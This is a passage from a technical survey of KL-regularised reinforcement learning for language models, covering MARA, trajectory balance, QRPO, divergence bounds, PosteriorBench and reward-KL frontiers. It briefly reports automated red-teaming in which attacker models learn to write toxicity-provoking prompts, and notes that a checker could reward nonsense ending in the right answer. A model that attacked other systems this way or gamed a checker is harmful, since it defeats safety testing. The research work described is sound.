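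The paper's remedy provides evidence in the other direction. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) changes the rewards of all responses above a threshold. It picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor z and gives every other good response y the reward

r(x, z) + β · log( π_ref(z|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

This makes all good responses equally likely in the target. In the toy case with C and D counted as good, each gets 0.24. On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. The same β controls both the pull toward MARA's target and the ordinary pull, so if sampling noise alone caused the collapse, these runs should have collapsed too. Uneven original odds and training noise probably both contributed to the collapse.

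A fall in pass@k is harder to attribute to a narrow target, and mode-dropping explains it better. With a yes/no reward, the exact target raises the probability of a correct answer on every prompt where the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Pass@k for independent attempts depends only on that probability and rises with it for every k. If pass@k falls on the training problems, the model has not reached the target and has probably stopped producing rare correct solutions. On new problems, poor generalisation could also cause the fall.

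#### Changing the target

On open-ended tasks, the rewards are graded and the target can be narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues used one reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on users' conversations and another to test it. RLOO is the basic policy gradient with the leave-one-out baseline described above, and the two MARA rows differ in the direction of the KL penalty. In every column, higher numbers mean better or more varied responses.

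| Model | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training made word sequences more varied here but meanings less varied. The number of distinct answers fell slightly, but the drop is well within the standard error of about 0.25. MARA improved the test reward and two of the diversity measures but did not restore the variety of meaning. On two drug-design tasks, it found slightly more high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations, with no clear gain in structural variety.

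MARA also discards information. It treats D (reward 5) and C (reward 2) as equally good, and it removes the reference model's preference among good responses. This could in principle be dangerous for long text. A checker that tests only the final answer would accept any nonsense that ends in the right number, and a uniform target over all accepted responses would consist mostly of such nonsense. In practice, training probably avoids this problem because it starts from a model that hardly ever writes such responses.

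Other remedies also change more than the divergence. *SAGE* (2026) attributes mode sharpening to reverse KL but addresses it by reshaping the reference distribution with a guide function. It reports better results on single attempts and pass@k. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If the trainer treats the result as a fixed weight, the update follows the forward-KL gradient of distributional policy gradients, with the reward as the unnormalised target. The method therefore changes both the divergence and the target, so better results would not show which change was responsible.

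In the published version of the MARA paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) are more cautious than in the first version. They say that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that fixes the target and varies the divergence, as Go and colleagues did earlier. A similar test on a reasoning model would have to compare the model's diversity with that of the exact target, because either the target or the divergence could explain a drop in diversity from the reference model.

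## Squared-error losses that fit log-probabilities to rewards

At the target distribution π*, the adjusted reward from the previous section, R = r − β · log(π/π_ref), equals β log Z(x) for every response to a prompt. Policy gradients move the model toward this target using samples from the current model. Squared-error losses instead penalise differences in R between responses to the same prompt, and those responses can come from any source. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call the constancy of R across responses "generation consistency". They prove that the variance of R over a sampling distribution μ is zero only at π*, provided μ can produce every response the reference model can.

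The loss needs no importance weights, so the trainer doesn't have to know how likely a stored response was under the model or person that wrote it. The choice of sampling distribution μ shouldn't affect where training ends if the network can fit the target exactly, but otherwise it determines which errors count most.

### Four ways to handle Z

The methods share one squared error:

L = E_μ[ ( r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − V(x) )² ]

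V(x) stands for β log Z(x), and the methods differ in how they supply it.

#### A learned constant

Trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Trajectory balance*, makes log Z a trainable parameter. It comes from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and learn to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive score. An early use was generating varied drug-like molecules. A molecule can come together in many orders, and the general loss allows for this. Left-to-right text has only one order, so the loss reduces to

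( log Z_θ + log π_θ(y|x) − log P(y) )²

where P(y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) is the unnormalised target. This is the squared error above divided by β². A single number is enough for one prompt, but training on many prompts takes a second network that predicts Z from the prompt. Richemond and colleagues trained such a network alongside the language model in 2024.

#### A batch average

Whitammer and colleagues note that taking gradient steps on log Z amounts to keeping a moving average of the gap between log P and log π_θ. A trainer with several responses to the same prompt can compute this average directly and skip the extra network. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA), using 20 responses per prompt in their main experiments on mathematics and summaries.

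They describe the average as an estimate of log Z, but it averages logarithms, so its expected value for samples from the current model is log Z − KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which equals log Z only when π_θ = π*. At the start of the toy case, the expected value is 0.53 while log Z is 1.27, and drawing more responses does not close the gap. The discrepancy is harmless because subtracting the average turns the loss into the variance of R, which still has its minimum at π*. Tang and colleagues' algorithm, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), subtracts the average over the other responses to the prompt, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

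#### Differences between two responses

REBEL, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, fits the difference between two rewards:

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · [ log( π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] )²

Both responses have the same β log Z, so it cancels, as in DPO. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so REBEL with both responses drawn from μ has the same objective as the batch-average loss, up to a constant factor.

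#### A reward with a known Z

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), change the reward instead. They replace each score with its quantile, the share of reference-model responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards vary continuously, the quantile of a random reference response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For every prompt, then,

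Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

V is now a known constant, and training can use a single scored response per prompt. To estimate the quantiles, the trainer has to sample and score reference responses beforehand, between 1 and 20 per prompt in the experiments.

Changing the reward also changes the target. Only ranks matter now, and no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of about 1/β. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the new target as an approximation to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1. In the toy case the quantiles of A to D are 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00. At β = 0.1 the quantile target gives D a probability of only 0.047, because D's lead of three points over C has become a lead of 0.01. (Four discrete responses do not fit the formula for Z, so this figure uses the exact sum. Matrenok and colleagues also treat rewards with few possible values separately.)

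They justify the change by arguing that Z is hard to estimate from samples of exp(r/β). They calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. The exp(KL) rule given earlier requires fewer samples, but still about 5 × 10²¹.

Quantiles are much easier to estimate, but the noise still matters when β is small. With 20 reference responses and a true quantile of 0.9, the standard error is 0.067. The loss's target for the change in log-probability is quantile/β minus a constant, so the error in that target is 0.67 nats at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues also use β = 0.003, where the error is 22 nats.

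### One update on A and B

Suppose the model is still the reference model, β is 1, and the batch contains one A and one B. Both log-ratios are zero, so R is 0 for A and 1 for B. A is 0.5 below the batch average and B is 0.5 above it, so the update raises B's log-probability and lowers A's. With one adjustable score per response and a learning rate of 0.1, B's log-probability rises by 0.064 and A's falls by 0.036. REBEL's update on this pair is in the same direction.

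The target, however, makes B less likely than the reference model does. A loss with the exact β log Z of 1.27 takes this into account: R is too low by 1.27 for A and by 0.27 for B, so both log-probabilities should fall. B's still rises on the first step, by 0.033, because A has further to fall and the other responses share the probability it gives up. The losses separate if training continues on A and B alone:

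| Loss | A | B | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch average or difference | 0.380 | 0.516 | 0.104 |
| Exact Z | 0.168 | 0.229 | 0.603 |

The exact-Z loss recovers the target probabilities of A and B, and therefore the correct total probability of C and D, which never appeared in the data. The batch-average and difference losses determine only the ratio of B to A, and they leave B with more than twice its target probability. A loss with a learned Z also determines only this ratio, because Z can take any value that fits both responses.

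Matrenok and colleagues also favor absolute rewards. They argue that pairwise methods often widen the gap between two responses by lowering the probability of both, which shifts probability to text outside the data. In the toy case, the exact loss correctly moves more probability to unseen responses than the relative losses do, which suggests that such a shift isn't always an error. But the exact loss can't determine how to split the combined probability of 0.603 between C and D, and this simple model would give most of it to C, the more common of the two.

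### The gradient on and off policy

If the trainer treats the samples as fixed, the gradient of half the variance is

∇L = −β · E_μ[ (R(y) − R̄) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

where R̄ is the average of R under μ. When μ is the current model, the R̄ term averages to zero, and the rest is β² times the reverse-KL gradient. Whitammer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trajectory balance, where the factor is 2. On fresh samples, then, these losses are another way to write the KL-penalised policy gradient with a baseline.

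Tang and colleagues checked this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MATH, using four responses per problem and β = 0.001. The policy gradient and AGRO's basic update each improved test performance by about 4% over the reference model.

When samples don't come from the current policy, the R̄ term no longer averages to zero, and removing it changes where training ends. The penalty also differs, because the squared loss contains the squared log-ratio (the K2 estimate from the previous section), whose gradient matches the KL penalty's only on samples from the current policy. In a small simulation by Tang and colleagues using responses from the reference model, AGRO converged to π*, but the ordinary KL-penalised policy gradient did not.

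In the toy case, the ordinary method's off-policy objective has no maximum. A's reward is below average, so the objective contains the term −0.318 · log π(A), which grows without limit as A's probability goes to zero, while the KL penalty stays finite. A squared log-ratio grows faster than a logarithm, and it stops A's probability at its target.

On MATH, the difference mattered mainly when the data were very old. When Tang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of responses from the reference model with β = 0.01, AGRO reached better peak performance than a policy gradient with a token-level KL penalty. When they replaced about half of the fresh samples with earlier ones from a buffer, the two methods did not differ significantly.

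#### How the model can avoid its own errors

The model could also reduce the loss by avoiding responses with large errors, but the gradient above leaves out this effect, even on fresh samples. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) separates the two effects and argues that ordinary training is right to omit this one. The toy case supports this. D starts with by far the largest error because it is much too rare. The usual gradient raises D's score by 0.045, the same as the reverse-KL step, while the full gradient, which includes the omitted effect, lowers it by 0.052.

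Tang and colleagues nevertheless got their best on-policy result from the full gradient, which gave a gain of about 7%, compared with 4% for the usual gradient, averaged over two runs. The yes/no reward may explain this. At β = 0.001 the penalty has little effect, so R is close to the reward, and its variance falls as the model approaches either always succeeding or always failing. The full gradient then raises the probability of correct answers only on problems that the model already solves about half the time or more. This can raise average accuracy, as a majority vote can, but accuracy on hard problems falls. The result is therefore weak evidence that the full gradient brings a model closer to π*.

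Dall'Antonia and colleagues propose reversing the avoidance effect only for responses that the model produces too rarely. Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, further raises the probability of these responses, with a push that grows with the squared error. They prove that it has the same interior equilibrium as trajectory balance in an idealised model where every response has its own parameter. They report faster convergence when matching distributions with several peaks and generating structured objects. The method still can't reinforce a rare response until it has sampled that response.

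### Training on stored samples

GFlowNet researchers tested trajectory balance on sequences before anyone applied it to large language models. Whitammer and colleagues trained a small transformer to write antimicrobial peptides (short proteins, here up to 60 amino acids), using a classifier's output as the reward. The best 100 of 2,048 samples had an average reward of 0.85 and differed from each other by an average of 18.4 edits. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged a reward of 0.80 and 8.4 edits. Because the classifier supplied both the training reward and the test score, the result shows a good fit to the classifier but does not establish that the peptides work.

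Hu and colleagues brought GFlowNet training to language models in 2024. Lee and colleagues then used trajectory balance for automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to write prompts that provoke harmful answers from another. TBA builds on both and uses the objective's tolerance for old samples to speed up training. Several processors continuously generate responses and store them in a shared buffer, while another trains on the buffer's contents. At regular intervals, the generators receive the latest weights and the trainer receives the new responses. The trainer draws some of its data from the newest responses and the rest from the whole buffer, favoring high-reward responses in some experiments.

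Bartoldson and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs, each taking 82 minutes on four A100 processors. This was 1.8 points higher than with an asynchronous version of DPO, and training was 1.5 times as fast. VinePPO, a PPO variant with comparable accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long to train.

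A 410-million-parameter model trained with TBA to summarize Reddit posts had a win rate of 0.86, as judged by a larger reward model. PPO also scored 0.86, online DPO 0.85 and RLOO 0.82. TBA's advantage on this task is more speed than quality, and part of the speed comes from the system design.

The red-teaming results are more mixed than the paper's claim of better diversity suggests. In the table, diversity is the average cosine distance between prompts.

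| Attacker and method | Processors | Hours | Diversity | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trajectory balance | 1 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| GPT-2, TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trajectory balance | 1 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 98.1% |

With GPT-2, TBA was faster but produced less varied attacks, even with 64 processors. With Llama, diversity rose slightly and total processor time rose from 37 to 46 hours. More searching helped within TBA, since both diversity and success rose between 4 and 64 processors.

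### Results with quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods on fixed datasets. SimPO is a preference method that adjusts for response length. The first four columns of figures show length-corrected win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, which tests answers to general instructions. The last column shows the average percentage of test cases that the model's programs passed on LeetCode problems.

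| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO has the best score or ties for it in every column, though its lead is small on Mistral. QRPO and REBEL both use the numerical reward, whereas DPO and SimPO use only which response scored higher. But REBEL did worse than DPO on LeetCode, so using the numerical reward isn't enough to explain QRPO's results. REBEL is designed to repeat the fit several times, but Matrenok and colleagues ran it with a fixed reference model, so these scores may understate its performance.

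The Magpie-Air results also complicate the case for precise scores. The best QRPO models there used a single reference response per prompt, so every estimated quantile was either 0 or 1, recording only whether the training response scored at least as well as one answer from the reference model. QRPO's advantage on this dataset must therefore come from something other than finely graded rewards, perhaps from giving each response its own fixed target. More reference responses did help when the model trained on its own earlier samples.

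### Stale samples and low log-probabilities

Suppose the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β is 0.004, the final value in TBA's standard GSM8K settings. If a correct and a wrong answer have equal reference probabilities, their target log-probabilities differ by 250 nats. In on-policy training, a wrong answer soon becomes too rare to be sampled again, so it no longer contributes to the updates. Training from a buffer keeps reusing the answer, and each time the loss pushes its log-probability further down. Because all responses share the same network weights, these updates can also damage text that the model should keep.

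This would explain why Tang and colleagues saw performance crash in off-policy training without a penalty, but not in on-policy training. With a penalty, the squared loss eventually pulls the log-probability back up, but the correction can be very large. If a stored response has become 300 nats less likely than under the reference model, then at β = 0.01 the penalty adds 3 to its R, while the rewards range only from 0 to 1. In a batch of 20, this one response raises the average by 0.15 and so pushes the other 19 down. Long responses are more prone to such large corrections because their log-ratios add up over tokens. Tang and colleagues recommend making β roughly proportional to one over the response length.

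TBA's experiments also show that training on too many old samples hurts performance. In the summary task, the win rate was 0.80 when 60% of the samples came from the newest batch and 0.82 when 50% did, but 0.67 when 40% did. GSM8K was more sensitive to old samples, and its standard settings drew 95% of samples from the newest batch. Training on GSM8K also became unstable when the final β was around 0.003.

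### Openings that collapse and responses that never appear

A whole-response loss produces one error per response and applies it to every token, so it can't distinguish a good opening from a good ending. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, link this to two failures in language models trained as GFlowNets. In prefix collapse, different responses come to share nearly the same opening. In length bias, responses become systematically too short or too long. Replay buffers that favour high-reward responses make both worse because the same few openings keep returning.

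An earlier remedy, subtrajectory balance, compares every pair of positions in a response and treats each position as a possible ending. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can satisfy many of these conditions by changing when it stops instead of which words it writes. Their own loss keeps trajectory balance for the full response and adds an error for each opening, measured from the start of the text. The target for an opening depends on the best scores that the same response reaches later. This gives early tokens a clearer signal, but the target is optimistic because other continuations of the same opening may do worse. The extra errors also move the optimum away from π*, though by less when they have a smaller weight. To broaden the buffer, Wang and colleagues select responses for reward, variety and a spread of lengths. They report better and more varied molecules from language models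 that write chemical formulas as text.

None of these changes provides a training signal for responses that never appear in the data, so squared losses have the same limit as the earlier methods. The proofs that a model with zero loss matches the target distribution assume that μ covers every possible response, which a finite dataset of long texts never does.

Squared losses have an advantage here because another model can supply the missing response. Suppose the trainer adds a D written by another model to a batch with one A and one B. The values of R are then 0, 1 and 5, with an average of 2, so the update raises D's score and lowers those of A and B. The trainer doesn't need to estimate how likely the other model was to write D. Matrenok and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With QRPO at β = 0.1, the Llama model learned more from its own samples than from a stronger model's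 answers. At β = 0.003, where the target is much further from the reference model, the stronger model's answers gave the best results, and Llama's own samples came close only with many reference responses per prompt.

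## Measuring how close a trained model is to the target

A rising average reward does not show that a model is approaching π*. In the toy case at β = 1, the target has an average reward of 2.68. A model that answers D 54% of the time and A otherwise has the same average, although it never produces B or C. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.61 and its forward KL is infinite. A model that always answers D has an average of 5, above the target's.

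Xun and colleagues found the same problem with real text. They had a language model write 1,024 system prompts, each meant to make a small model use an em dash in a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*. For a yes/no property, the average reward is the hit rate, the share of responses that have the property. The system prompt with the highest hit rate, 99%, asked for em dashes as section markers. Another prompt, chosen by its estimated reverse KL, asked for them within ordinary prose and had a hit rate of 17%. The target was the set of reviews in which the original model uses an em dash unprompted. Relative to that target, the forward KL was 23.0 for the first prompt and 11.2 for the second, and the reverse KL was 32.9 and 16.0.

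### Both divergences depend on log Z

Write w(y) for the weight π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β)/π(y|x), where π is the trained model. The two divergences are then

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − E_π[log w]

KL(π* ‖ π) = E_π*[log w] − log Z

The average in the first line is the model's average adjusted reward divided by β, so we can estimate it from the model's own samples alone. The average in the second line requires samples from the target. Both KL estimates also depend on log Z, and an error in log Z shifts them in opposite directions. If the estimate of log Z is 0.5 too low, the reverse KL estimate will be 0.5 too low and the forward KL estimate 0.5 too high.

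Ranking two models by their divergence from the same target doesn't require log Z, because it cancels in the difference between the two divergences. But without log Z, a developer can't tell whether the better model is close to the target or far from it.

### Lower and upper bounds

The importance-sampling estimate of Z, an average of K weights, is correct on average, but its logarithm is on average too low. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so overestimates of Z raise it less than underestimates lower it. For K independent draws from any sampling distribution q, with q in place of π in the weights, this gives a lower bound:

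E[ log( (1/K) Σ w(y_i) ) ] ≤ log Z

The upper bound uses the same formula but replaces one of the K draws with an exact sample from the target. This makes sets of draws with a large average weight more common, by just enough to push the expected logarithm above log Z. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. In the toy case, where log Z is 1.27 and q is the reference model, they are:

| Samples K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
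|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.68 |
| 64 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.28 |

The upper bound is useful because a wide gap between it and the lower bound can reveal responses that are almost entirely missing from the model's own samples. The earlier model produces D once in a million responses and keeps the others in the target's proportions. With weights computed from its own samples, the lower bound with K = 1,000 is 0.74. The weights in nearly every batch are all equal, so the estimated reverse KL is about zero, although the true value is 0.54. The upper bound is 3.47, because the exact target sample is a D in 42% of cases and D has a very large weight.

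Zhao and colleagues derived versions of both bounds for sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples partial responses as it generates them. The average weight becomes a product over tokens, and the quantity inside both expectations is

log Π_t [ (1/K) Σ_i w_t(y^i_{1:t}) ]

where w_t is the weight that the i-th partial response receives at token t. For the upper bound, one of the K responses is again an exact target sample, and the algorithm keeps a copy of it through every resampling step. The difference between the bounds also limits how far the procedure's own output can be from the target: it is at least as large as the sum of the two KLs between a response that the procedure returns and π*.

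Rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target when the reward has a known maximum and acceptances aren't too rare. Exact samples are also available when the task is to fill in missing text. Zhao and colleagues had a model write 25 tokens, hid the first 15 and treated the last 10 as given, so the hidden tokens were an exact sample of what the model might have written before that ending. But rejection sampling is impractical with many learned rewards or at a small β. Without exact samples, only the lower bound is available, which makes reverse KL look smaller than it is, and forward KL can't be measured directly.

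#### Findings from 2024

Zhao and colleagues first tested the bounds on toxic stories from the small TinyStories model, with a target restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. Simple importance sampling from the original model generally found none, so its lower bound was useless. Resampling with learned predictions eventually brought the two bounds together, and using the predictions to choose each token did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

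They then measured both divergences for trained models. PPO minimises reverse KL, and distributional policy gradients (DPG) minimise forward KL. Contrastive twist learning (CTL), their own method, trains the token-by-token predictions with a forward-KL objective. Each cell gives reverse KL, then forward KL.

| Task | PPO | DPG | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
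| One-star reviews | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Missing text | 19.37 / 14.07 | 13.27 / 4.90 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL and CTL the lowest forward KL, in line with their objectives, but on the reviews PPO was worst on both. DPG's large lead on missing text probably comes from its data, since it trained on exact target samples there while PPO trained only on its own samples. A method's objective therefore predicts its final divergences poorly, at least for models this small and texts this short.

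### PosteriorBench

For their benchmark, Xun and colleagues did without bounds and counted. With yes/no targets, Z is simply the probability that the original model shows the property. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B and searched the text for seven behaviours:

- an em dash
- a Chinese character
- a mention of ChatGPT
- a mention of goblins
- a profanity
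- a word repeated three times in a row
- a phrase of the form "it's not X, it's Y"

In 108 of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, at least 500 responses were hits. This puts the standard error of log Z below about 0.05. The benchmark uses 21 of these combinations as tasks, three for each behaviour, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

A method receives the original model and a yes/no check, and must build a sampler for one task. Its compute is measured in model calls. Generating a response, computing its probability and taking a gradient step on it each count as one call, a simplification accurate to within a factor of two. The finished sampler must produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time and use at most two calls per response.

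Xun and colleagues then compare the sampler's hits with the original model's hits using KL divergence in both directions. Forward KL uses 250 exact samples held out from every method. Each sample can add at most 50 nats, so a single missed response does not make the score infinite. A sampler with a hit rate below 10% gets the score of a stand-in that always repeats one prewritten hit, which has a capped forward KL of 50 nats.

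Because the scores exclude misses, they don't measure the full distance between the trained model and π*. Any miss makes the full reverse KL infinite. The full forward KL, without the cap, is the forward KL between hits plus log(1/h), where h is the hit rate. The log term is 2.3 nats at a hit rate of 10% and 0.1 nats at 91%.

#### Results by cost

Methods that don't train the model barely improved beyond about 100,000 calls. These include choosing among system prompts, mixing several of them, and steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exact samples found by rejection sampling did worse at first, but it caught up after about a million calls and kept improving.

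In one task, the prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means and the target behavior is profanity, which appears in about 1 in 18,000 of the original model's answers. After 3.7 million calls, SFT had a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3. The selected system prompt used 19,000 calls and had a forward KL of 25.1 and a reverse KL of 25.2. It produced tirades, whereas the original model, when it swears, usually puts a swear word in an otherwise normal definition. Steering produced near-gibberish, with a forward KL of 50.0 and a reverse KL of 47.3.

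Almost none of the earlier training methods beat SFT with the same number of calls. The tests covered GDC, f-DPG with forward KL (KL-DPG) and with Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS-DPG), CTL, and generative flow networks trained with subtrajectory balance. The table gives averages at about 500,000 calls, with 63 runs per method.

| Method | Failed runs | Forward KL (capped) | Reverse KL | Median hit rate |
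|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| Generative flow network | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| CTL | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| KL-DPG | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

JS-DPG had a median hit rate of 2.1%, so at least half of its runs failed. SFT led except at the flow network's largest budget, where the flow network's reverse KL was lower than SFT's by less than one standard error.

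#### Why rare behaviours decide the ranking

The earlier methods failed only on behaviours with a probability below 1%, and mostly on those below 1 in 10,000. The flow network's average forward KL is 13.5 nats, of which 7.9 comes from ten failed runs at 50 nats each. Its other 53 runs average 6.6, which is lower than SFT's 10.0, but SFT's average includes the hard tasks that the flow network failed.

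With a yes/no check, a method learns nothing about the behaviour until it draws a hit. For the rarest task, an SFT run uses 750,000 of its million calls on draws and finds about eight hits. It can then train on those eight hits thousands of times. GDC and the two DPG methods use each hit for a single update and discard it, so a few hits may not move the model far enough to produce more. The flow network keeps a buffer of its best responses, which may be why it had the lowest forward KL among the earlier methods.

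Xun and colleagues checked whether their rules had caused the failures. Lowering the required hit rate to 1% allowed most of KL-DPG's failed runs to pass but few of the other methods' failed runs, since most of the samplers that still failed never produced a hit in 1,024 draws. The lower threshold also helped SFT more than its competitors. SFT could then submit earlier checkpoints, which reduced its forward KL from 10.0 to 4.6 but also reduced its median hit rate to 7.9%. Results generally got worse when each method chose its final checkpoint by its own published rule.

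The tuning was slightly uneven. SFT has no published recipe for this problem, so Xun and colleagues gave it the best settings they found on two practice tasks. When they tuned methods from earlier papers, they kept the default settings unless another setting was significantly better. This difference in tuning seems too small to explain the gaps on rare behaviours.

#### Picking a sampler and using it

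The benchmark also compares ways to choose among candidate samplers without exact samples. The best score estimates log Z minus the reverse KL between hits, which is the lower bound on log Z with K = 1. Choosing by hit rate, which is in effect choosing by average reward, gave the highest KL in both directions across all 108 combinations. Mixing up to 16 good system prompts reduced forward KL without raising reverse KL, because different prompts cover different ways of showing the behaviour.

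A common use for such a sampler is estimating how often the original model misbehaves. Xun and colleagues did this by importance sampling with 960 draws from each sampler. SFT at its largest budget had the smallest average error among the samplers used alone, 1.4 nats, or a factor of about four. The best system prompts were off by 3 to 4.5 nats, a factor of 20 to 90. Errors rose with forward KL (rank correlation 0.90), and poor samplers mostly underestimated the probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis predict such underestimates when there are too few samples. They are dangerous in a safety test because they make a behaviour look rarer than it is.

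#### Limits of the benchmark

Every target in PosteriorBench is a yes/no condition. A graded reward gives a method a signal to follow before its first complete success, and both annealing and twist learning were designed to exploit that. Xun and colleagues excluded methods that require graded scores, so the results don't show how those methods compare. The results also don't show whether SFT would keep its lead on a target defined by a learned reward at moderate β.

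Most of the evidence also comes from one small model and responses of at most 50 tokens. Two further tests used full answers of up to 2,048 tokens, which language models judged for encouraging suicide or claiming to have a human body. All methods did worse, even though these behaviours appeared in roughly 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 1,200 answers, far more often than the rarest benchmark tasks. KL rose partly because it adds up over tokens. SFT reached the 10% hit rate only after overfitting its training examples. On models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, Xun and colleagues tested only the methods without training, and these again had high KLs.

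### The frontier of reward against KL

Researchers training with PPO or GRPO usually plot average reward against KL from the reference model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) adds a curve showing the highest average reward possible at each KL. The reward-weighted target at each β is a point on that curve, because no other distribution with the same KL has a higher average reward.

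They prove that the target's gain in reward over the reference model is

β · [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ]

In the toy case at β = 1, the two divergences are 1.41 and 0.74, and their sum matches the gain from 0.53 to 2.68. More usefully, the whole curve can be estimated from reference samples, before any training. For n scored responses to a prompt, let w̄_i be exp(r_i/β) divided by the sum of these factors. Then

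average reward ≈ Σ w̄_i · r_i

KL from the reference model ≈ Σ w̄_i · log(n · w̄_i)

Repeating this for many values of β traces the curve, and the same samples serve for all of them.

A model's distance below the curve is the difference in reward between the model and the target with the same KL from the reference model. By the identity for J(π), this difference equals that target's β times the model's reverse KL to the target. The plot therefore measures reverse KL, with log Z estimated from the reference samples, and contains no information about forward KL.

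#### Best-of-N, PPO and GRPO

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the curve from 10,000 reference responses per prompt on two tasks: giving safe answers to harmful requests, with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, and summarising Reddit posts, with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. They compared the curve with best-of-N for N up to 10,000 and with sweeps of PPO and GRPO settings. The table shows the largest gain in reward within the range of KL that each curve covers.

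| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N stayed close to the curve at every KL, while PPO and GRPO were well below it. The best GRPO runs reached only about three quarters of the estimated limit. The PPO figure for summaries comes from a run that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered too noisy to plot. The run they plotted gained 0.187, less than half the limit.

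They describe the shortfall as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because best-of-N can generate up to 10,000 candidates for each answer and use the reward model to choose among them. PPO and GRPO have to compress what they learn into one set of weights for all prompts, and the trained model answers only once. That compression may explain some of the gap. The incorrect KL penalty in GRPO's standard implementation seems a less likely cause, because in the toy case at β = 1 its optimum has an average reward of 4.01, only 0.06 below the limit at the same KL.

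#### When the samples miss the best responses

The estimated curve is based only on responses sampled from the reference model. In the toy case, 53% of sets of 64 samples contain no D. The curve from a typical set without D ends at a reward of 2 and a KL of 2.40, although the highest achievable reward at that KL is about 3.6. The plot would then show the exact target at β = 1, which has a reward of 2.68, as unachievable.

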